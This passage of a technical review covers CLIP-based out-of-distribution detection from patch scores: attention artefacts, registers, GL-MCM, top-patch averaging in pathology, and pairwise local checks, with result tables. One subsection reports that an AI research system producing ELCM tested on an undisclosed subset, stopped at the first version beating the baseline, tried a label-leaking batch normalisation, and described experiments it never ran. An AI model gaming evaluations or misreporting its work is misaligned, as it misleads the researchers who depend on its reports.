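The class maps themselves have a related problem. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) mapped the similarity between CLIP's unmodified patch outputs and the name of an object in the picture. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the background's average from the object's. The difference should be positive, but it was negative by 10 to 28 percentage points for all five versions of CLIP on all four datasets, which means that the background matched the object's name better on average than the object did.

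The main cause seems to be the last attention layer, where queries and keys link patches that show different things. Li, Wang and colleagues compared values with values instead of queries with keys, so that each patch draws mainly on itself and patches like it. With ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context, a set of labelled scenes, this change alone raised the difference from −16.7 to +29.1 points. An earlier paper, *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), had likewise traced the inversion to CLIP's pooling.

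These results support dropping the queries and keys, as MaskCLIP does, but MaskCLIP's maps have other faults. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023), which presents a later segmentation method that starts from these maps, describes them as noisy. On PASCAL Context, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 22.4% for MaskCLIP and 29.3% for CLIP Surgery, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues.

Their second finding is less worrying for patch confidence. The raw maps also contain bright spots in irrelevant places, and an empty text prompt produces nearly the same spots as a real class name, so they must come largely from features that raise the similarity to every class. The softmax cancels anything added equally to every class at a patch, as the second row of the table shows, but a detector that used raw cosines would keep the spots. Whether the softmax also reduces the inversion is unclear, because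 the measurements concern one class at a time.

### What newer backbones changed

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the network somewhere else to store global information. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image and that the network discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four. Training with registers eliminated the unusually long tokens in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a classifier trained with labels.

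Removing the long tokens made DINOv2's patch features better for locating objects, but evidently did not improve those of OpenCLIP, the model closest to the detectors discussed here. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, an algorithm that finds objects from patch features without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to avoid it. A small set of neurons produces the long tokens, and redirecting those neurons' output to an extra token at test time works about as well as training with registers. The method also reduced the artefacts in vision-language models, so a detector could in principle apply it to an existing CLIP model.

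*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) extends the question to other designs, including PVT and Swin, which average their patches as convolutional networks do. It defines outliers as the longest 2% of tokens in each model. Every model has such tokens by definition, so finding them isn't enough to show that a model stores global information in them. They would also have to behave differently from the rest.

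Some recent models keep their registers for further use. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model for sequences of images, uses them to pass information from one image to another. With registers, patch tokens don't have to store global information, but self-attention still mixes information between patches.

MaskCLIP's value-only path, introduced in 2021, remains in wide use for CLIP. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) still includes it as a reference when evaluating ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Detectors that read patches this way get a score for each position with almost no extra computation, but each score can depend on any part of the image. A user who needs to rule out influence from outside a region has to crop the image or use a network with small receptive fields.

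## The most confident patch as a second score

The simplest way to use patch confidences is to keep the highest one. Alone, it is a poor detector for ImageNet, but adding it to a global score cuts that score's error rate by about a sixth. Most of the direct evidence comes from GL-MCM, which Miyai and colleagues first released in 2023 and published in revised form in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025.

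### Why the detector adds two scores

GL-MCM starts from the best-patch score, using the patch confidence $c_j$ from CLIP's value-only path. Miyai and colleagues call this score L-MCM, for local MCM:

$$S_{\text{L-MCM}} = \max_j \, c_j$$

The detector adds it, with a weight $\lambda$, to MCM, the corresponding score for the whole image:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + \lambda \, S_{\text{L-MCM}}$$

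The best-patch score is meant for photographs where the known object is small or shares the picture with unknown objects. In these photographs, the pooled vector mostly describes other things, but a patch on the known object can still match that object's name.

The global score is meant for large objects. Miyai and colleagues suspected that comparing individual patches with class names would work badly for an object that covers many patches. An elephant that fills the frame covers most of the 196 patches in CLIP's 14 by 14 grid, but many of those patches contain only grey skin, and none contains the animal's full outline. *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching* (2026) points out that a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" describes an entire photograph, so its vector is an imperfect standard for a patch.

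Adding the global and best-patch scores can separate ID from OOD images when neither score can do so alone. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a photograph of a large dog has a global score of 5 and a best-patch score of 2, a photograph of a small dog has scores of 2 and 5, and an OOD image scores 3 on both. The global score ranks the OOD image above the small dog, and the best-patch score ranks it above the large dog. With $\lambda = 1$, the sums are 7 for each dog and 6 for the OOD image, so a threshold between 6 and 7 separates them. Miyai and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted the scores of COCO photographs against those of OOD plant photographs. MCM tended to miss known objects that occupied only part of the picture, the best patch tended to miss those that filled it, and the sum gave the least overlap between ID and OOD scores.

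### A weak score that still helped on ImageNet

The ImageNet test used the 50,000 validation photographs as ID images and four OOD sets: iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The model was CLIP with ViT-B/16, the temperature was 1, and the only prompt was "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.74% and an AUROC of 90.77%. The most confident patch alone was far worse, at 73.59% and 73.73%. The sum of the two scores reached 35.25% and 91.51%, better than either part. The columns for the sum in the results for each set come from Miyai and colleagues' code page, which gives two values of $\lambda$.

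| OOD set (FPR95 / AUROC, %) | MCM | Best patch alone | Sum, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Sum, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91 / 94.61 | 49.19 / 86.96 | 17.46 / 96.44 | 15.18 / 96.71 |
| SUN | 37.59 / 92.57 | 73.65 / 76.62 | 30.73 / 93.45 | 30.42 / 93.09 |
| Places | 44.69 / 89.77 | 79.14 / 71.86 | 37.65 / 90.64 | 38.85 / 89.90 |
| Textures | 57.77 / 86.11 | 92.39 / 59.48 | 55.23 / 85.54 | 57.93 / 83.63 |

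A weak score can improve a strong one if it makes different mistakes. On iNaturalist, the two scores had AUROCs of 94.61% and 86.96%. If both were normally distributed with the same spread for ID and OOD images, and their errors were independent, the best weighted sum could reach an AUROC of about 97.5%. The sum actually reached 96.71% at $\lambda = 1$, which suggests that the errors overlapped but were far from identical.

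On average, FPR95 fell by 7.5 percentage points, while AUROC rose by only 0.7. The FPR95 threshold depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, and these probably include many in which the known object is small or crowded. Raising the scores of these few images lets the detector use a stricter threshold, but it barely changes the ranking of a typical pair of images.

Miyai and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain on ImageNet, whose photographs supposedly show a single object. One is that a characteristic detail can identify an object better than the whole view does. For a jacamar, a small bird that is one of the thousand classes, the patch showing its long bill might match its name best. The other is that many of the photographs also contain unknown objects, especially people. In a photograph from the class "cradle", for example, a baby counts as an unknown object and may take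 up more of the picture than the cradle does.

On Textures, the most confident patch was little better than chance as a score, so adding it mostly added noise. AUROC fell from 86.11% to 85.54% at $\lambda = 0.5$, and by 2.5 points at $\lambda = 1$. FPR95 improved at the lower weight and barely changed at the higher one. Some of the AUROC loss may come from the labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Textures images labelled "striped" often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, so a detector that recognises the zebra scores worse.

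But mislabelled images can't explain the overall gain, because the largest improvement came on iNaturalist, the cleanest of the standard sets in their audit. There, the sum with $\lambda = 0.5$ accepted 44% fewer OOD images than MCM.

The two values of $\lambda$ gave nearly the same average FPR95, so the result doesn't depend on tuning $\lambda$ precisely. The code page recommends 0.5 for ordinary OOD detection, and the higher AUROC there justifies that choice. A weight of 1 does not give the two scores equal influence, because the score that varies more from image to image has more effect on the ranking.

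### Tests in which every familiar image is mixed

Miyai and colleagues designed GL-MCM for cleaning collections of internet photographs, where a user can crop out unknown objects later. This use calls for the any-patch rule. To test GL-MCM on this task, they built two ID sets from photographs that each show objects of one known class and at least one unknown object.

The larger set contains 5,000 photographs from COCO, with 60 known and 20 unknown classes. The known classes include animals, food and furniture, while the unknown ones include people, vehicles and kitchen appliances. Miyai and colleagues mostly kept related classes on the same side of the split, and they counted people and potted plants as unknown because both are common in the OOD test sets. The smaller set contains 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, with 14 known and 6 unknown classes. They tested each ID set against five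 OOD sets: iNaturalist, SUN, Textures, a selection from ImageNet-22K, and photographs from the other collection that showed none of the known classes.

With ViT-B/16 and $\lambda = 1$, adding the best patch lowered the average FPR95 from 73.96% to 62.21% on COCO and from 38.88% to 31.12% on VOC. The 2023 version also gives results for the best patch alone and for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Its COCO averages for ViT-B/16 differ slightly from those in the revised version.

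| Test and model (FPR95 / AUROC, %) | MCM | Best patch alone | Sum, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ViT-B/16 | 75.34 / 85.84 | 64.55 / 83.86 | 61.72 / 88.10 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 75.11 / 84.31 | 61.01 / 85.96 | 62.37 / 87.78 |
| VOC, ViT-B/16 | 38.88 / 92.86 | 48.72 / 88.08 | 31.12 / 93.81 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 42.88 / 91.95 | 36.44 / 93.96 | 25.82 / 95.37 |

The best patch did much better here than on ImageNet. On COCO, it had a lower FPR95 than MCM with both models, as one would expect when every ID image contains a distraction. The sum had the highest AUROC in all four rows, but not always the lowest FPR95. With ViT-B/16 on COCO, the best patch alone accepted 50.72% of SUN images, while the sum accepted 61.58% because MCM's rate was so high (84.94%). On Textures, the sum did worse than MCM (71.94% against 67.36%).

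Miyai and colleagues also compared MCM and GL-MCM at thresholds where both accepted about the same number of OOD images (0.0178 for MCM and 0.0358 for GL-MCM's summed score). MCM then accepted 3,247 of the 5,000 COCO photographs and GL-MCM accepted 3,817. Traffic lights gained the most, from 279 accepted photographs to 412. Cats rose from 279 to 347, dogs from 152 to 197 and bottles from 77 to 109. No class had fewer accepted photographs in total under GL-MCM. A traffic light usually fills a small part of a street scene, among cars that this test counts as unknown, so a local score should help there.

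In GL-MCM, a high value of one score can make up for a low value of the other. MCM's threshold corresponds to the best-matching class name leading by about 0.07 in cosine similarity, as calculated earlier. GL-MCM's threshold requires the global lead and the best patch's lead to add up to about 0.15. A photograph with a global lead of 0.05 therefore fails under MCM, but GL-MCM accepts it if its best patch leads by 0.11. GL-MCM still rejects an OOD image with the same patch lead but a global lead of only 0.02.

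The sum also outperformed MCM when the ID photographs showed several known classes as well as unknown objects. On such COCO images, it reduced the average FPR95 from 62.30% to 45.02% with ViT-B/16 and from 48.21% to 34.41% with ResNet-50.

### Results with other versions of CLIP

Part of the pattern found with ViT-B/16 reverses with ResNet-50. The best patch beat the global score on both metrics in both mixed-image tests, and on COCO the best patch alone had a slightly lower FPR95 than the sum. Textures accounts for much of the difference between the two models. With COCO as the ID data, the best patch lowered FPR95 on Textures from 73.74% to 45.08% with ResNet-50 but raised it from 67.36% to 84.96% with ViT-B/16.

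One possible cause is that the patch vectors are exact terms of the pooled sum in the ResNet but only approximate ones in the ViT, whose earlier layers also mix information between patches. Another possible cause is that the ResNet has only 49 patches, so an OOD image has fewer chances to produce a misleading one. No experiment separates these causes.

In *SeTAR*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) independently repeated the comparison while testing a way to simplify CLIP's weight matrices. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, they measured an average FPR95 of 43.09% for MCM and 35.29% for the sum. On VOC, the figures were 37.24% and 29.44%. These agree well with the original results, so the gain with this model is reproducible.

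The improvement on ImageNet did not carry over to a larger version of CLIP. With that model, using the sum instead of MCM raised FPR95 from 37.19% to 40.65% and lowered AUROC from 91.73% to 89.98%. On VOC, the sum still helped, lowering FPR95 from 52.21% to 43.96%. A user who replaces ViT-B/16 with a stronger model therefore shouldn't assume that the best patch will still help on photographs of single objects. A smaller $\lambda$ might have reduced the loss in performance on ImageNet, since Li, Xiong and colleagues' formula gives both scores equal weight.

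That formula also defines the local score slightly differently from L-MCM. It takes each class's highest cosine over all patches, then applies a single softmax across the classes. If one patch matches "dog" and another matches "cat", each match lowers the other's probability. L-MCM applies a softmax at each patch, so a good match for "cat" in one patch doesn't reduce the confidence in "dog" in another. L-MCM is therefore better suited to photographs that contain several known objects.

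### Near-OOD images and camera traps

Most of the tests so far compare known objects with images that look quite different from them. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) measures the same two scores on harder data.

ImageNet-X divides ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 unknown. It splits each group of classes that share an immediate parent in a hierarchy of word meanings, so a dalmatian is known and a Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, is unknown. Because both halves come from the same collection, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to variants of ImageNet that include artistic renditions and corrupted images.

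Their other tests use images from specialised fields. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Its known classes are 91 animal classes, and its unknown classes are 90 other animals and "empty", for photographs with no animal. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, half of them known.

| Test | MCM, AUROC (%) | GL-MCM, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet against iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O | 90.52 | 92.08 |
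| ImageNet against SSB-hard and NINCO | 63.72 | 67.43 |
| ImageNet-X | 74.32 | 75.36 |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 68.83 | 70.79 |
| iWildCam | 76.42 | 72.46 |
| FMoW | 52.80 | 52.85 |

Adding the most confident patch's score improved detection on every ImageNet-based test, including those with closely related classes. The improvement is modest, and near-OOD detection remains poor. On SSB-hard, Li, Xiong and colleagues found that GL-MCM still accepted 85.62% of the supposedly OOD images at the 95% threshold, compared with 89.28% for MCM. A large share of SSB-hard images do show known objects, so even a perfect detector would have a high acceptance rate there, though lower than GL-MCM's.

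A local score is limited on near-OOD images. A patch of white fur is evidence for several dog breeds, and focusing on it can discard the overall shape that would tell them apart. The local score still improves detection on ImageNet-X, but only by one point of AUROC.

On iWildCam, adding the best patch made detection worse. Without extra training, CLIP named the correct animal in only 7.63% of the known-class images from familiar camera locations and 14.68% of those from new ones. Empty photographs may be a particular problem for a score based on the best patch, because any of their 196 patches of vegetation and shadow could resemble one of 91 animals. The published results don't separate empty photographs from those of unknown animals, so this explanation is untested. On FMoW, both scores were close to chance.

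### Other ways to combine the patches

The best patch is only one possible summary of the patch scores. Miyai and colleagues compared several others with ViT-B/16. The closest rival assigns every patch to its best-matching class and averages the confidences of the patches assigned to each class. It then takes the highest of these class averages. If $I(k)$ is the set of patches assigned to class $k$, the score is

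$$S_{\text{avg}} = \max_k \frac{1}{|I(k)|} \sum_{j \in I(k)} c_j$$

They tested the best-patch score both on its own and added to the global MCM score. They also tried taking the higher of the two scores instead of adding them.

| Combination (FPR95 / AUROC, %) | ImageNet | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best patch plus MCM (GL-MCM) | 35.25 / 91.51 | 62.21 / 87.94 | 31.12 / 93.81 |
| Class average plus MCM | 33.62 / 91.84 | 63.62 / 87.97 | 37.94 / 93.36 |
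| Class average alone | 74.72 / 73.49 | 64.27 / 81.58 | 59.70 / 86.04 |
| Higher of best patch and MCM | 51.50 / 85.29 | 63.38 / 84.96 | 47.30 / 89.15 |

The class average was slightly better than the best patch on ImageNet, about equal on COCO and clearly worse in FPR95 on VOC. Miyai and colleagues kept the maximum partly because it is easier to implement. The results support adding local evidence to global evidence much more clearly than they support using the maximum to summarise the local evidence.

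Even with class averages, a single bad patch can decide the score unless the formula requires a minimum number of patches per class. If only one patch in the picture matches "airplane" best, the average for "airplane" is just that patch's confidence.

Taking the higher of the two scores did badly because a wrongly high value in either one is enough for an OOD image to be accepted. The best-patch score is the highest of 196 values, so it tends to be the larger of the two, and a low global score often has no effect. When the two scores are added instead, a low global score always lowers the total.

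Replacing the softmax with raw cosine similarities raised FPR95 to 53.10% on ImageNet and 90.86% on COCO. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP's maps contain bright spots that match every class name, since the softmax removes whatever all the names share. Scores based on the variance of the cosines or the entropy of the probabilities had an FPR95 of about 80% on both tests. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so a confident patch has low entropy. But the formula as printed uses the patch with the highest entropy, which is the least confident one, so the poor result is only weak evidence about how an entropy score would perform on the most confident patch.

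The temperature also affects how much each part contributes to the sum. Suppose again that a detector has 60 classes and that a patch matches all names equally well except the best one. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.06 gives a confidence of 0.87, a lead of 0.10 gives 0.997 and a lead of 0.14 gives more than 0.9999. Because the best-patch score comes from the patch with the largest lead, many images would score just below 1. The small differences between their scores could still rank these images if the detector used that score alone, but in a sum they would be negligible beside differences in the global score. At a temperature of 1, the same three leads give almost evenly spaced confidences.

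### The cost of taking a maximum

A maximum ignores every patch except one, so it is only as reliable as the most misleading patch in the picture. Suppose each of the $N$ patches in an OOD image has a probability $q$ of passing the threshold, independently of the others. The probability that at least one passes is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

With $q = 0.1\%$ and a 14 by 14 grid (196 patches), about 18% of OOD images pass. Doubling the resolution in each direction gives 784 patches, and about 54% pass. To keep the pass rate at 5%, $q$ would have to be about 0.026% for the smaller grid and 0.0065% for the larger one.

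Real patches are correlated, which lowers these figures. If the 196 patches behaved like 49 independent ones, about 4.8% of OOD images would pass instead of 18%. If all 196 were perfectly correlated, only 0.1% would. For the same reason, a finer grid over the same image adds fewer independent chances to pass than the number of patches suggests.

Errors can also cluster in certain images, such as those with a texture that resembles a known object. Suppose 10% of OOD images have such a texture, each of their patches has a 1% chance of passing, and the other images never produce an error. The average error rate per patch is still 0.1%, but about 8.6% of OOD images pass. Collecting more test images without such textures would not reveal this problem.

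In practice, a detector recalibrates its threshold on the best-patch scores of ID images. If a finer grid raised the best-patch scores of ID and OOD images by the same amount, recalibration would cancel the increase and FPR95 would stay the same.

A finer grid may not raise the highest patch scores of ID and OOD images equally, however. Suppose the patch scores in an OOD image are independent and follow a bell curve. The median highest score is then 2.69 standard deviations above the mean with 196 patches and 3.13 with 784. In an ID image, the best patch usually lies on the known object. If its score is 4 standard deviations above the same mean on both grids, its margin over the OOD median shrinks from 1.31 to 0.87. Recalibration can't restore that margin. A finer grid helps only if it raises the ID scores by giving a clearer view of the object, as it might for a distant traffic light.

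The number of class names has a similar effect, because each patch can match any of them. Results for the best patch alone with ViT-B/16 are consistent with this. On iNaturalist, FPR95 was 27.70% with VOC's 14 known classes, 40.98% with COCO's 60 and 49.19% with ImageNet's 1,000. FPR95 also rose with the number of classes on SUN and Textures. The ID photographs also differed between these tests, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

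Adding the global score limits the damage from a single misleading patch but doesn't eliminate it, since a high enough patch score can still push the image over the threshold. The same problem arises in pathology, where microscope slides are so large that a network has to examine them tile by tile. *iMIL4PATH*, a system for diagnosing colorectal tissue, was trained on the several tiles of each slide that scored as most severe, rather than only the top one. Tile predictions are still noisy early in training, so relying on the highest one can make learning slow and unstable.

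## Selecting, weighting and training patches

A best-patch score can be misleading because it depends on one stray patch, because the highest-scoring patch fits several similar classes, or because the network never learned to score patches. Researchers have proposed remedies for each problem, but most of their methods also change something else, such as the prompts or the global score. The most informative comparison is therefore between the full method and the same method with only the remedy removed.

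### Averaging the ten best patches

Averaging several high scores limits the influence of any single patch. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to microscope slides of tumours, where diseased tissue often fills only a small part of an enormous image. Its detector, ZIO, cuts each slide into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and encodes them with CONCH, a model that matches pathology images with text, much as CLIP does for everyday images.

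ZIO represents each known class by a prototype, a vector in the space that images and text share. The prototype gives equal weight to the text vector for the disease and to the mean of ten patches from one example slide, namely those that match the text best. For a new slide, ZIO takes the cosine $s_{jk}$ between each patch $j$ and each class prototype $k$. It averages the highest $m = 10$ cosines for each class, then keeps the best class:

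$$S_{\text{top-}m} = \max_k \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j \in T_m(k)} s_{jk}$$

Here $T_m(k)$ is the set of the $m$ patches that match class $k$ best. Because ZIO selects patches separately for each class, ten misleading patches that resemble ten different diseases don't reinforce one another.

Suppose an OOD image has one stray patch that scores 8 and scores of 2 everywhere else, while a known object fills ten patches that each score 6. The maximum ranks the OOD image higher, at 8 against 6, but the average of the ten highest scores ranks it lower, at 2.6 against 6. A known object that fills only one patch, with a score of 8 there and 2 elsewhere, would also average 2.6. The number of patches averaged therefore has to suit the smallest object that matters. Ten patches are 5% of CLIP's 14 by 14 grid, which is more than a distant traffic light would fill, but only 0.2% of a slide with 5,000 patches.

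Averaging a fixed number of the highest patch scores also causes trouble when slides differ in size. If the patch scores in an unfamiliar slide were independent and followed a bell curve, the ten highest of 1,000 would average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the ten highest of 10,000 about 3.35. Large unfamiliar slides would then score higher than small ones purely by chance. Averaging a fixed share of the patches would remove most of this effect, but it could dilute the effect of a small tumour on a large slide's score.

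Kahya and colleagues tried averaging over 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 patches on slides of rare brain tumours, with seven known types. Averaging over ten worked best, with AUROCs of 86.33% against lymphomas and related disorders, 88.70% against meningiomas and 74.93% against all 118 unknown types together. In ZIO, the number of patches averaged, $m$, is also the number of patches from the example slide used to build the prototype, so part of the advantage over a single patch may come from better prototypes.

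A second version of ZIO uses a different model, TITAN, to encode the whole slide as one vector. The table compares the two versions when the known classes are the two most common types of lung cancer. CPTAC and PLCO are collections of slides.

| Unfamiliar slides (FPR95 / AUROC, %) | Ten best patches per class | One vector per slide |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, CPTAC | 1.97 / 99.44 | 4.93 / 98.89 |
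| Breast cancer, PLCO | 15.92 / 96.42 | 27.02 / 95.65 |
| Breast cancer, CPTAC | 53.46 / 86.59 | 25.12 / 95.12 |
| Colon cancer, PLCO | 18.96 / 96.31 | 6.57 / 98.79 |
| Colon cancer, CPTAC | 80.00 / 81.15 | 6.39 / 98.65 |

The patch version does well on brain tumours, which look very different from lung cancer. Breast and colon cancers have the same glandular structure as one of the known lung cancers, so an unfamiliar slide can easily contain ten convincing patches. The known slides also come from CPTAC, so the patch version may do much better on PLCO partly because laboratories prepare and scan slides differently, which would make PLCO slides easier to tell apart from the known ones.

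The patch version was also weaker on the brain tumours. Kahya and colleagues suggest that this is because patches lack the wider tissue context needed to separate similar tumours. The same explanation would fit the colon results, but the two versions use different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context.

### A weighting scheme from an AI research system

Entropy-Weighted Local Concept Matching (ELCM) gives more weight to patches with a clear class preference, whereas an average weights all the selected patches equally. An AI system devised ELCM after Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave it the GL-MCM paper with its source files and code, as described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. The system listed GL-MCM's limitations, proposed an improvement, had a coding agent implement and test it, and wrote a paper about the result. The people who checked that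 paper included an expert on the baseline, Atsuyuki Miyai, who also led the work on GL-MCM.

ELCM keeps GL-MCM's global score and replaces the single best patch with a weighted sum:

1. Compute the class probabilities $p_{jk}$ at each patch and their entropy, $H_j = -\sum_k p_{jk} \log p_{jk}$. Drop the quarter of patches with the highest entropy.
2. For each remaining patch, compute $\gamma_j$, the ratio of the patch confidence $c_j$ to the mean of the patch's three highest probabilities.
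3. Keep the 16 patches with the highest $\gamma_j c_j$.
4. Give each a weight $w_j$ that falls from 1 for the lowest entropies to 0.1 for the highest.
5. Add up $w_j \gamma_j c_j$ over the 16 patches, multiply by $\lambda = 0.5$ and add the global score.

The test used CLIP with ViT-B/16, ImageNet as the ID data and the usual four OOD sets.

| OOD set (FPR95 / AUROC, %) | GL-MCM | ELCM |
|---|---|---|
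| iNaturalist | 17.2 / 96.9 | 14.0 / 97.5 |
| SUN | 28.4 / 93.1 | 22.0 / 91.5 |
| Places | 36.6 / 90.5 | 32.0 / 92.0 |
| Textures | 57.6 / 84.6 | 51.0 / 86.6 |
| Average | 35.0 / 91.3 | 29.8 / 91.9 |

A drop of 5.2 points in FPR95 would be a substantial gain for a method that needs no training, but the evidence for it is weak. Miyai and colleagues note that the experiment used only a subset of the images, a fact the generated paper does not disclose. An AI reviewer of an earlier version, which reported the same average results, gave the sample size as 100 images per set.

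The system probably also tested ELCM and GL-MCM on different samples. With 100 OOD images, FPR95 must be a whole percentage, as all four ELCM values are. The GL-MCM values are not, so they can't come from 100 images, though they would fit 500. If the samples do differ, the standard error of the 5.2-point difference is about 2.4 points, before counting uncertainty in the threshold.

The search procedure also favours lucky results. In the improvement stage, the system could revise its code up to 50 times and stopped once a version beat the baseline. Miyai and colleagues tried about ten ideas for each baseline paper to find one that worked, and they acknowledge that some successes may be due to chance. In other attempts to improve GL-MCM, the system normalised scores within each batch of images. This is invalid because the test code processes ID and OOD images in separate batches, so the batch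 average reveals whether an image is ID or OOD. Miyai and colleagues found no such leak in the papers they released.

The factor $\gamma_j$ adds almost nothing in the generated paper's own results, although the paper credits it with much of the gain. Switching it off left FPR95 at 29.75% and lowered AUROC only from 91.89% to 91.87%. The factor has so little effect because its values are close to 1 at a temperature of 1. For example, a patch whose three best cosines are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 has a $\gamma_j$ of about 1.03.

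Entropy has more scope to affect the result. At this temperature, the entropy of a patch is approximately

$$H_j \approx \log K - \tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname{Var}_k(s_{jk})$$

so low entropy means that the patch's cosines vary widely from one class name to another. That variance worked badly as a score in the GL-MCM experiments, but ELCM uses it only to select and weight patches. No published test removes the entropy step while leaving everything else unchanged.

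A fair test would also have to retune $\lambda$. The 16 weights add up to about 9, so ELCM's local term is several times as large as GL-MCM's single-patch term at the same $\lambda$. The larger term alone could explain some of the difference between the methods. Selecting 16 patches seemed to help, since using all the patches that passed the entropy filter raised FPR95 to 32.50%, but using all of them also makes the sum larger. Removing the global score raised FPR95 to 80.50%.

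Human comments in the margins of the generated paper identify other errors. The paper claims to remove a "spatial correlation" component in one experiment, but ELCM never had one, so the results are identical with and without it. A passage on alternative scoring formulas describes experiments that the system never ran. The reviewers found little justification for the method's individual steps and said it resembled "a solution produced through the agent's trial-and-error process".

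### Checking a class against its closest rival

Neither averaging nor weighting helps when many patches fit a similar known class, as white fur fits several dog breeds. Jia and Wang's (2026) detector, Pairwise Witness Local Rejection (*PWLR*), looks for details that favour one class over a specific rival. A language model describes these details in advance.

GPT-5.1 first chooses five similar-looking rivals for each known class from the same broad visual family. For example, the jacamar is one of the rivals for the African grey, a parrot. For each pair, the model is given example photographs of both classes and writes short phrases about visible parts of the known class that would distinguish it from the rival. The phrases may not describe the background or setting. PWLR then checks the phrases on ID images and keeps those that match their own class more strongly than the rival and the other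 classes. This filter removes only 3% of the phrases.

At test time, PWLR works in four steps:

1. Choose the five most plausible classes from the whole image, using both class names and average image vectors from the training set.
2. Divide the image into nine crops and encode each. The response to a phrase is the mean of its two highest cosines over the crops.
3. Put the responses on a common scale and average them into $\phi_{yr}$, the support for class $y$ over rival $r$.
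4. Combine this local support with the global class score.

If phrases for the opposite comparison exist, positive support for the rival counts against the class. The local score of class $y$ is its weakest result over its set of rivals $R(y)$:

$$A_y = \min_{r \in R(y)} \left( \phi_{yr} - \max(\phi_{ry}, 0) \right)$$

Since $A_y$ and the global class score $G_y$ have different scales, PWLR converts each to its rank among the values from a separate set of ID images. With $F_A$ and $F_G$ as these ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, the score of the image is

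$$S_{\text{PWLR}} = \max_y \left( 0.4 \, F_A(A_y) + 0.6 \, F_G(G_y) \right)$$

For example, a class with a global rank of 0.9 and a local rank of 0.3 scores 0.66, while a class with ranks of 0.7 and 0.8 scores 0.74, so PWLR chooses the second. In practice, PWLR seldom has a choice of rivals because it discards those too dissimilar to the class. This leaves 103 comparisons for 100 classes, about one per class.

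Jia and Wang added PWLR to existing detectors, including NegLabel and CSP. NegLabel compares an image with many words outside the known classes, and CSP uses broader category names in a similar way. The tests used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and SigLIP2, a newer model similar to CLIP, as the image model. On three of the cleaner or harder OOD sets, PWLR lowered the average FPR95 from 16.03% to 12.53% with NegLabel and from 17.79% to 13.37% with CSP.

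Those gains include the effect of the average training images, which NegLabel and CSP don't use. A better-matched test on NINCO removes only the pairwise check. Another control shuffles the rivals, so PWLR compares each class with the wrong ones. The PWLR figures are averages over three runs of phrase writing.

| Version (FPR95 / AUROC, %) | With NegLabel | With CSP |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 20.98 / 95.31 | 23.74 / 94.19 |
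| PWLR without the pairwise check | 20.25 / 95.58 | 22.01 / 94.62 |
| PWLR with shuffled rivals | 19.15 / 96.07 | 20.97 / 95.69 |
| Full PWLR | 16.97 / 96.28 | 18.49 / 95.91 |

The pairwise check accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 points by which FPR95 fell with NegLabel, and for 3.5 of the 5.3 points with CSP. Shuffling the rivals removes about two-thirds of this reduction, so choosing the right rival matters, but 70% to 83% of the AUROC benefit remains, possibly because every phrase goes into a prompt that also names the class, such as "a photo of an African grey with" followed by the detail. The response therefore also measures ordinary local evidence for the class, whichever rival the phrase was meant to exclude.

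Local evidence alone did worse than global evidence alone, as with GL-MCM. On the harder sets, PWLR's FPR95 was 18.67% with only the global part, 31.90% with only the pairwise check and 16.42% with both.

Near-OOD detection remains difficult even with these checks. When Jia and Wang treated 100 bird species as known and another 100 as unknown, adding PWLR to MCM lowered FPR95 from 63.72% to 60.07%. On pet breeds it fell further, from 38.01% to 27.77%. With a different image model, DFN2B, adding PWLR changed FPR95 by at most 0.05 points on either dataset. PWLR improved AUROC in all 24 combinations of detector, model and dataset, and FPR95 in 22 of them.

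The phrases describe differences between known classes, which may not separate those classes from unknown ones. A hooked beak separates an African grey from a jacamar, but an unfamiliar parrot has a hooked beak too. PWLR can reject that parrot only if some other detail is missing or the global score is low. The extra crops also make PWLR slower. On the same graphics card, NegLabel took 37 milliseconds per image alone and 164 with PWLR.

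### Learning prompts from patches

The methods so far use image encoders that were not trained to score patches against a particular list of classes. Oza and Patel (2020) included such training in an early design, described in *Utilizing Patch-Level Category Activation Patterns for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*. Their convolutional network has two branches, one that classifies the whole image and one that records which classes the patches activate. Another network learns to detect unfamiliar images from the output of both branches. GL-MCM also separates global and local evidence, but it adds the two scores with a fixed weight instead of learning how to combine them.

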